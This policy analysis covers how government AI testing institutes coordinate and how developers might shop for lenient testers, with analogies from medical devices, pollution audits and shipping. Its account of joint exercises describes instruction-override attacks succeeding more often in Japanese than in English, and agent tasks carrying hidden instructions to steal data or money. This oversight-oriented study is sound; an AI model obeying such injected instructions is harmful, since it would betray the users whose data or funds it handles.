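Government AI institutes have agreed on much of how to test models, and they sometimes test the same model together. They have agreed on much less about access, and nothing they have published commits them to help an institute that a developer shuts out. They also haven't promised to accept each other's test results, whereas EU countries have to accept each other's car approvals.

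### The International Network

In November 2024, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany were also possible members, having signed the founding statement in Seoul that May, but according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), two American cabinet secretaries announced in September that Kenya would be the last member for the time being.

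The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the American institute would be the first chair and that members would "harmonize approaches and minimize duplication of resources". Less duplication saves money, but it also leaves fewer overlapping tests that institutes could use to check one another.

In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), members "plan" to do research, build common practices for testing, find shared ways to interpret results, and help other countries take part. Their testing work "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate", so each member decides for itself what to share.

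Members met again in San Diego in December 2025, and by February 2026 they had renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", which fits the group's narrower focus on the science of evaluation. The UK is coordinating the Network in 2026.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the agreed principles that members published in February. Testers should have a clear objective, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Members had not settled how much testers should reveal about their methods, or what to prioritise when money and time are short.

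### What the best-practice document asks

More detailed guidance followed in July 2026 with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It is for outside evaluators, especially new ones, that run existing automated tests. Its main steps are:

1. Decide why the test is necessary and exactly which ability it should measure.
2. Check that the chosen questions measure that ability and are neither too easy nor too hard to separate one model from another.
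3. Divide the questions into separate sets. Two to five are for trying things out, roughly 70–80% of the total are for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% are for the published result.
4. Start with small runs to catch faults, then run the full test several times and keep complete logs.
5. Compare automated grades with a sample of human judgements, look for signs that the model cheated, and report the margin of error.

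The third step stops a tester from tuning its prompts on the same questions it reports, which would inflate the score.

Some of the advice would make it easier to spot a tester catering to a developer. Testers should record whether a model's safeguards were on or off and why, so a reader of the full report could recognise a shallow test. The glossary also recommends preregistration, in which a tester writes down and approves its experiments before receiving the model. If the tester published that plan, outsiders could see whether it later dropped an experiment the developer disliked.

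None of this is binding. Most of the instructions are worded as "should", and the document provides for no inspections or penalties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is firmer on some of the same points, requiring evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

The guidance also leaves out red teaming, agent tests and uplift studies, which make up much of an in-depth test of a leading model. It sets no minimum testing time and does not specify which version of a model a developer should supply, so an evaluator could follow every step with four days' access to the finished product. It gives testers no right to publish.

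Members released the document at a meeting in Seoul, along with separate papers by three institutes, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or get round safeguards. France's institute advised that testers with few resources run light tests first and go deeper if they find something. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone. Members plan to work next on guidance for testing agents.

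### Three joint exercises

Members have tested models together three times, mainly to compare their methods.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | Led it with the UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Helped analyse the hacking tests |
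| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for each set of tests | Agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking | Not among the listed participants |

The first exercise is the clearest example of honest testers getting different results. All three institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the same school maths problems. Singapore's team initially scored it at 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the British and 96.4% for the Americans. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and that they had set different limits on how much it could write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after they fixed these differences, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

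The reading test produced a wider gap that was not due to a fault. On a scale of 0 to 100, the American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore's at 77.5 and the British at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the others kept theirs basic. The stated margins of error for the American and British scores were below half a point, so chance can't explain their gap of more than nine points.

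If this had been a test of a dangerous ability, the British result would have made the model look safer. A developer that knew how the teams worked could have picked the British test for that reason, even though nobody had made it more lenient.

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and ways to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran them in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests. An AI model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language checked the grades.

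*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human and AI graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu answers. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, people judged 111 unacceptable, but the AI grader caught only 52 of those. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice. A tester with time only for automated grading could therefore produce a milder report without meaning to.

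The human annotators also disagreed with each other. A French annotator and an English-language annotator saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the instructions were detailed enough to use. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

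The Japanese team found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. A tester working only in English would have badly underestimated this weakness, which is a good argument for having testers in several countries.

The second exercise also had a part on hacking. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits the United States, among others, with helping to analyse that part. The American institute is not listed as a participant in the language tests.

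In the third exercise, testers gave two models tools and tasks to carry out. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. Annotators disagreed about what counted as safe, for example whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some also gave a pass or fail to tasks that others marked as impossible to judge.

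In the hacking tests, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia each changed different settings to see which mattered. Doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly helped. Making its output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, swaps the two models in this last result. The mistake is small, but someone who read only the summary would choose the wrong settings for both.

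All nine members other than the United States took part in the third exercise. Neither Seah and colleagues nor the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the United States, although the testers used software that CAISI, the American institute, had written for one of the hacking tests. The results came out in July 2025, a month after the Commerce secretary re-established the institute as CAISI. The reorganisation may explain its absence, but neither account gives a reason. The United States was still in the Network that December, when CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting.

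These exercises show little about how the institutes would handle an unwilling developer. The first two used models that anyone could download, so the developers could not refuse. The second and third reports also leave out which model got which score, which spared the developers embarrassment.

### What the UK and the United States share

The British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as a more detailed basis for the cooperation they had announced the previous November. In a statement to UK Parliament (2024), the responsible minister said the two governments intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations and run at least one joint test of a public model. They would also share information about models' capabilities and risks and explore exchanging staff, according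 to ExecutiveGov's *US, UK Eye Shared Approach to AI Safety Testing; Gina Raimondo Quoted*.

In June 2024, UK AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its US counterpart, which did not sign its own agreement with Anthropic until August. This is the best example so far of one tester's access helping another that had not yet secured its own.

That autumn, the American institute, then called US AISI, and its British counterpart tested the upgraded Sonnet before its release and published a joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the work as "separate but complementary tests". In December the two institutes published a second report, on OpenAI's o1, with separate chapters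 for the British software tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The work was therefore joint in that both teams examined the same model and reported together, but each remained responsible for its own tests.

Working this way gives some protection against catering. If one institute quietly dropped a finding from a joint report, the other would probably notice, at least if they had exchanged drafts.

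It is harder to tell what each side withheld. The American team was fairly open about its methods, publishing the instructions for the AI model that graded its safeguard tests. The only biology results MLex mentioned were American. The British team may not have run biology tests on the upgraded Sonnet, or it may have withheld the results because they could help someone make a weapon.

In 2025 both governments' institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The companies had a reason to cooperate because they learned how to fix their products.

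The two institutes continued to work together in 2026. They published a paper on how to analyse test logs, which the Network's guidance recommends, and in July they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

### How far does coordination go?

Testers can coordinate at several levels, and each level in the table generally asks more of them than the one above it.

| Level | What government testers have done |
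|---|---|
| Shared methods | Common software, the February 2026 principles and the July 2026 guidance |
| Joint tests | Three Network exercises; British and American tests of Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3 |
| Shared results | Code and logs in the first exercise; British results on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Shared access terms | None published, though some developers have given both the UK and the US deep access |
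| Collective response to a refusal | None publicly known |

Most of the Network's work is at the first two levels. Shared methods make it easier to notice when one institute's results are unusually mild, but they also make institutes easier to replace, which could slightly weaken a strict institute's bargaining position if there is no agreement on access.

The UK and the United States coordinate more closely than the full Network does, but they still arrange access separately. A developer can give one of them three weeks of access and the other three days without breaking any published agreement between the two governments.

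No published agreement obliges Network members to tell each other about a refusal or an alarming result. The British–American memorandum comes closest, because the two governments said they would share information about what models can do and how dangerous they are. That would cover many findings, but it might not cover a refusal, because a refusal leaves the tester with nothing to report about the model. The institutes may well warn each other informally, since their staff have worked together for years, and they may have confidential agreements that go further.

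Members also have no published commitment to act together when a developer excludes one of them. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, Britain's own ministers lobbied to restore access.

### Members want different things

The United States has been the most open about pursuing its own interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. CAISI's participation was also meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. UK AISI's post about the same principles mentioned none of these aims and instead discussed building trust in AI and confidence in using it.

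Governments' interests largely coincide on testing methods. American developers would rather face one familiar set of tests than ten different ones, and smaller institutes save money by using methods that others have already worked out. Interests diverge more over access. CAISI can see American models under its own agreements, so it gains little by defending another country's access, and would find it very hard to do so if the White House opposed it.

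Several other members care most about how models behave in their own languages and under their own laws. Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks for the third exercise and graded answers in Swahili. In the second exercise, Canada's institute found that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poetry made no sense under Canadian law, because that copyright had expired in 2016. These institutes can do useful work on models that are already public, so losing early access would probably hurt their work less than UK AISI's.

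The EU AI Office can compel access by law, so it needs other institutes' support less. An agreement to respond jointly when developers refuse access would therefore help UK AISI most. But it would put little pressure on developers without the backing of the United States and the EU, which have the least to gain from it.

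## Which rules would take away the advantage of shopping?

Developers gain from shopping only if they can choose their tester, keep unwelcome results private and satisfy everyone with one report. Other industries have rules against each of these, and some work well. But most of those rules apply to firms that need an examiner's approval before they can sell. Most AI developers need no such approval, so a rule that makes shopping harder may lead them to skip testing.

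### Publishing refusals and withdrawals

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes it hard for manufacturers to hide that they have left a notified body. Its original 2017 text has four relevant rules:

- A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment.
- If it withdraws before the decision, the body must tell all the other notified bodies through a shared electronic register.
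- When it applies to another body, it must declare any earlier withdrawal or refusal.
- Bodies must enter refused certificates in the register, where the public can see them.

A manufacturer can still leave a strict body, but the next body it applies to will know that it did. Under a similar duty in the Swiss ordinance on medical devices, which Lawbrary reproduces, applicants must also declare refusals and withdrawals in countries that have an agreement with Switzerland.

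These duties begin only when a manufacturer applies. The reporters who offered 14 notified bodies a fictitious hip implant were asking for quotations, and a manufacturer could probably still do that without leaving a record. A refusal also doesn't always mean the device is unsafe. Emergo by UL's *MDR and IVDR Notified Body Survey Data Through June 2023* reports that 75% of refusals happened because the application was incomplete or the device was outside the body's remit. A register has to give the reason for each refusal, or readers will assume that these devices were refused because they were dangerous.

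AI developers seldom make a formal application, so a similar rule would have to apply from some other point, such as the first exchange of terms about a particular model. At launch, the developer could list every tester that had asked for access or received an offer, with the model version and number of days each one got. If testers filed their own lists, comparing the lists would reveal any tester the developer had left out. Private evaluators would need contracts that let them disclose this information after a launch, even if their findings stayed confidential.

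The ban on parallel applications would be a bad rule to copy. It stops a manufacturer from collecting several opinions and using the most favorable, but AI testing benefits from several opinions, as long as the developer can't hide any. Using testers one after another would also take too long for a company that releases a model every ten weeks.

Disclosure wouldn't stop a developer from going straight to an easy tester, as sellers do in Farhi and colleagues' model. Readers would learn which testers were missing, but this would make a difference only if they cared.

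### Assigning testers instead of letting developers choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their auditors. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

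Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, picked at random, moved to the new system for 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

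1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and each factory had to use the one it got.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced return visits, known as back-checks, to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

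Late in the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of factories under the old system. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

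Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. So the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to impose severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

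The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so the pay probably helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. The experiment's two years may also have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

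A similar system for AI would not be expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the higher figure, 30 audits and six repeats would cost $21.6 million a year. That is well below UK AISI's annual budget, and a levy on developers could pay for it.

Finding enough testers would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all doing much the same work. A random draw among AI testers might send biologists to examine hacking, so an assigning body would have to draw separately within each speciality, sometimes from only one or two testers. The draw would then be fairly predictable, although a developer still couldn't replace the tester it got.

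Gujarat's factories also had a legal duty to file an audit and risked closure if they didn't. About three in ten still filed nothing in a typical year, some because they disputed that the duty applied to them. An AI developer that disliked its assigned tester could usually decline.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres in the American review. This is a limited form of assignment, because the Defense Department would designate the assessors. The plan names four candidates, including MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, but cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

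### Making a ship's record follow it

Ship inspection has a similar problem to AI testing because owners choose and pay the private bodies that inspect their ships. These bodies, called classification societies, check that a ship's structure and machinery meet technical rules. An owner could try to avoid an expensive repair by switching to another society.

The main societies have agreed on a way to stop this. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), from the International Association of Classification Societies, set out these steps for transfers from 2022:

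1. The new society gets the owner's permission to see the ship's record and notifies the old one within two working days.
2. The old society has two working days to send a list of overdue inspections and of repairs it has required, with their deadlines. It has a month to supply the full survey records.
3. For a ship under 15 years old, the new society must make sure the owner has dealt with everything overdue before it issues even a temporary certificate. For an older ship, the old society has to sign off the overdue items itself.
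4. Repairs that aren't yet due keep their original deadlines.

An owner can therefore change societies, but can't avoid an overdue repair by doing so. The one gap in the procedure is that if the list doesn't arrive within three working days, the new society may rely on the owner's copy.

Liberia, where many foreign owners register their ships, goes further. LISCR's *Change of Class* (2025), a letter from the company that runs the Liberian registry, tells the old society to complete overdue inspections and close all required repairs, whatever the ship's age. If a repair can't be closed, the registry asks for the reason. Liberia competes with other countries for ships, so its stricter rule is mild evidence that competition doesn't always lower standards.

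For AI, the old tester could pass its unresolved findings to the new one. Before publishing a favourable report, the new tester would have to say whether the developer had fixed them. For the most serious findings, the old tester would decide whether they had been fixed. A developer would then gain less by replacing a critical tester, and no one would have to make sensitive details public.

But a ship remains the same ship for decades, while a developer can retire a model within months. Findings would have to carry over from one of the developer's models to the next, and testers would need to agree on when a new model was different enough to start afresh. Current contracts also bar many evaluators from sharing their findings with rivals.

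### Letting other countries inspect

Countries that had no part in certifying a ship also inspect it. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), European and Canadian maritime authorities inspect foreign ships that enter their ports. They can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it and can ban repeat offenders. They carry out about 18,000 inspections a year. The Paris MoU (2026) reported that 4.18% of inspections in 2025 led to detention, up from 4.03% the year before, and that it banned 19 ships.

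The results affect a country's whole fleet. The authorities count the inspections and detentions of ships under each flag over three years, and put the worst performers on a black list. The limit allows for bad luck by treating a 7% detention rate as normal. A flag with *N* inspections goes on the list when its detentions exceed roughly

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*).

Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections, which gives a limit of about 15 detentions. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 44. Cameroon's detention rate of about 32% was the highest of the ten flags on the list, followed by Tanzania's at 29%.

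The authorities track classification societies in the same way. IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*, from a marine surveyors' institute, reports that 31 societies had the 60 inspections in three years needed to be ranked. The rankings count toward each ship's risk profile, which affects how often ports inspect it. An owner who picks a lenient society may therefore face more inspections.

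AI institutes can already inspect a foreign model after its release by buying access, much as a port can inspect a ship that has a valid certificate. If they compared their findings with the pre-release reports, they could identify testers that often missed problems. But they would have little data to work with. CAISI had completed only "more than 40" evaluations by May 2026, so even one of the busiest testers might not have reached the threshold of 60 used in shipping. Port inspections are also effective because ports can detain ships, and AI institutes mostly have no such power over models.

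In Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*, the Paris MoU's chairman and secretary-general said that port inspection has inherent limits against ships that never call at member ports, including "shadow fleets" and vessels under false flags. Testers in other countries similarly can't reach a model that a developer uses only inside the company or offers only to customers at home.

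### When should testers accept each other's results?

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts test results from any of the others. This rewards developers for finding the easiest tester unless a common minimum standard ensures that even that tester is reasonably demanding.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) requires the ship classification societies that the EU recognises to agree, where appropriate, to accept one another's certificates for materials and components, with "the most demanding and rigorous standards" as the reference. A society may still refuse to allow a part on board if it finds that the part doesn't match its certificate, but it must tell the other societies why.

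In a simple example, three AI institutes would find a dangerous ability with probabilities of 90%, 70% and 40%, and their chances of missing it are independent. A developer that wants an easy test picks the weakest institute the rules allow.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone finds the ability |
|---|---|
| All three test the model | 98% |
| Any one result counts, with no minimum | 40% |
| Any one result counts, with a minimum of 70% | 70% |
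| The same minimum, and the best institute retests one model in five | 75% |

The minimum standard removes most of the reward for shopping, but accepting a single result still loses most of the benefit of having three testers. Retesting one model in five directly recovers only a little of that benefit. Retesting would help more if the risk of it made the first tester more careful, as it did in Gujarat.

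Recognition could still be worthwhile if separate tests were so burdensome that developers often refused them all. If developers always accepted a single test but took part in three only 70% of the time, the single test with a minimum standard would find slightly more. Three tests would be better if developers took part in them more than about 71% of the time. AI institutes that shared access to one testing environment and worked at the same time might keep the burden low enough to avoid having to choose between one test and three.

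A common minimum standard for AI testing would have to cover access as well as test quality. It might require developers to give testers the near-final model, a version with safeguards off, ten working days for testing, and the right to disclose any limits on their work. A developer would then gain nothing by shopping among institutes for weaker terms on these points. The International Network's guidance sets no such conditions, so if institutes accepted each other's results now, they would be doing so without a common minimum.

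### Checking the testers

Private evaluators can compete by accepting weak contracts. To prevent this, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms that would set minimum requirements for access, independence and reporting. The paper cites AEF-1, a standard recommended by the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, evaluators disclose who did the work, what it covered and any limits on access or publication, and their pay can't depend on the result.

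The paper also proposes a remedy for selective access. If a company refuses to show auditors something without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. A developer could then no longer assume that hiding a weakness would leave its report unchanged.

The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" to enforce standard terms. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards need final government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them for serious violations and revoke the accreditation of the worst. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, similar to Gujarat's back-checks.

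Such a body would make it harder for a lenient private evaluator to stay in business. But *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI evaluation. The inspectors would have to come from that group and might hope to work for the evaluators they inspect. National institutes are also unlikely to let an outside body fine them, so a developer could still choose a lenient government.

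A clearinghouse would instead collect findings so that governments could compare them. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (Federation of American Scientists), proposes that Congress fund one for reports on AI abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, would receive the reports, decide which were urgent and pass them on. The reports are meant to give defenders time to prepare, but they could also show that one tester missed something another found.

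The Federation of American Scientists has also published a proposal for an AI evaluation clearinghouse. A clearinghouse would deter shopping only if it recorded tests that developers refused or cut short, because finished reports alone would leave out the most suspicious cases.

### Making access compulsory

The European Union's AI Act is the main existing law that can force a developer to open a leading model to a government tester. The European Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, in roughly this order:

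1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and other information.
2. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and set a deadline.
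4. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also demand that a developer restrict a risky model or withdraw it from the market.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the AI Office has used them to evaluate a model. The Act doesn't require the office to announce a request, and a developer that expects a fine may hand over the model without publicly contesting the request.

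Compulsory access removes the developer's choice more completely than any other remedy, because the Commission decides whether to test and who does it. But the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market. The power therefore looks better suited to investigating a released model than to testing every model before launch, and the testing may come too late to prevent a dangerous release.

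The EU's Code of Practice partly fills that gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers who sign it must get independent outside evaluations, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when the paper came out. Signatories also generally find their own evaluators, so they can still shop among them.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty requiring audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and of its developer's security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. This could stop developers in the member countries from shopping among testers or refusing to be tested, but it would achieve little unless the United States and China joined.

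### What could coordination make worse?

If all testers use the same exercises, they are likely to miss the same dangers, as Europe's car authorities did when they all relied on one laboratory test. Developers would also have a single set of exercises to train for. Testers can avoid much of this by agreeing on access and reporting terms while keeping some of their own exercises private. Their results would then be harder to compare, but readers would learn more from a disagreement between them.

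A common standard may also end up only as strict as the least demanding member will accept. Ten members that decide by consensus can't easily adopt a test that some of them lack the staff to run. And once a minimum exists, a developer can call anything above it unreasonable. The EU's rule for ship equipment avoids this by starting from the strictest standard, but the same approach would exclude weaker AI institutes unless stronger ones helped them. It might be better to let small institutes join a larger one's team than to lower the standard for everyone.

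Putting the results in one place would make political interference easier. At present a government can order only its own institute to stop publishing. If a single board controlled every report, one government might be able to block them all. To reduce this risk, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that several governments appoint and remove board members. Letting each institute publish on its own when the others disagreed would also help.

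Sharing sensitive findings with more institutes makes a leak more likely. If ten institutes each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a dangerous method in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. Testers could warn other institutes that a model had reached a certain level of danger without sharing the working method. The other institutes would then have to take part of the warning on trust.

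Developers might also refuse the whole group. In the earlier bargaining example, a developer would lose 12 units if two overlapping testers acted together and withheld their reports. If accepting their common terms meant losing 15, the developer would still refuse, and the public would lose both tests instead of one. The testers therefore can't demand more than the developer would lose by refusing, unless a law or a large customer increases that loss. Private evaluators that agreed to boycott a client could also face questions under competition law.

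Developers would also face different demands. When *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared, its authors knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. American companies would probably object to a long common test that their Chinese competitors could skip. Testing the Chinese models after release would only partly answer that objection, because it wouldn't delay their launches.

### If a developer's own government blocks access

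The White House's attempt in September 2026 to make UK AISI wait is a hard test for these remedies because the pressure came from a government rather than a developer looking for leniency.

| Remedy | What it could have changed in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The public would have learned of each exclusion at launch instead of through leaks |
| Assigned testers | Very little if American officials limited the pool to American testers |
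| Records that follow the developer | The next tester would have known of UK AISI's unresolved findings |
| Inspection after release | Britain could have tested the public versions, but with safeguards on |
| A common minimum standard | Other countries could have declined to rely on an American test alone |
| An oversight body | It could have criticised the exclusion but not overruled the White House |
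| Compulsory access | The EU could have demanded models on sale there, though Britain had no such power |

The EU's AI Act covers the underlying model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shared the same weights, so if Fable 5.1 was on sale in the EU, the AI Office could arguably have demanded access to those weights with the safeguards off.

An American export ban could still have stopped Anthropic from complying. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that export controls may limit what foreign nationals can see, and that China requires important data to stay in the country unless the government approves its transfer. If two markets' laws conflict, a developer may have to stop selling in one of them. European officials might then decide that one test isn't worth losing access to the model.

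The American clearinghouse could be especially easy to use against foreign testers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security would collect the warnings and also administers export controls. It would therefore have a say in which foreigners could receive the warnings. Clear rules on sharing with allies would help, but the American government could change them.

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get American models early. UK AISI would then at least know whether it could qualify and what security it needed. An institute that met the criteria and still couldn't get a model would have a stronger complaint, and American officials would find it harder to present a political decision as a technical one.

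Other countries could also make recognition reciprocal, accepting CAISI's results only if Washington let their institutes test American models under the common terms. That would give the White House a reason to allow those tests, but only if the countries required a test before a model went on sale. American developers can sell in most of these countries without a test, so refusing to recognise CAISI's results would currently do little harm to Washington or the developers.
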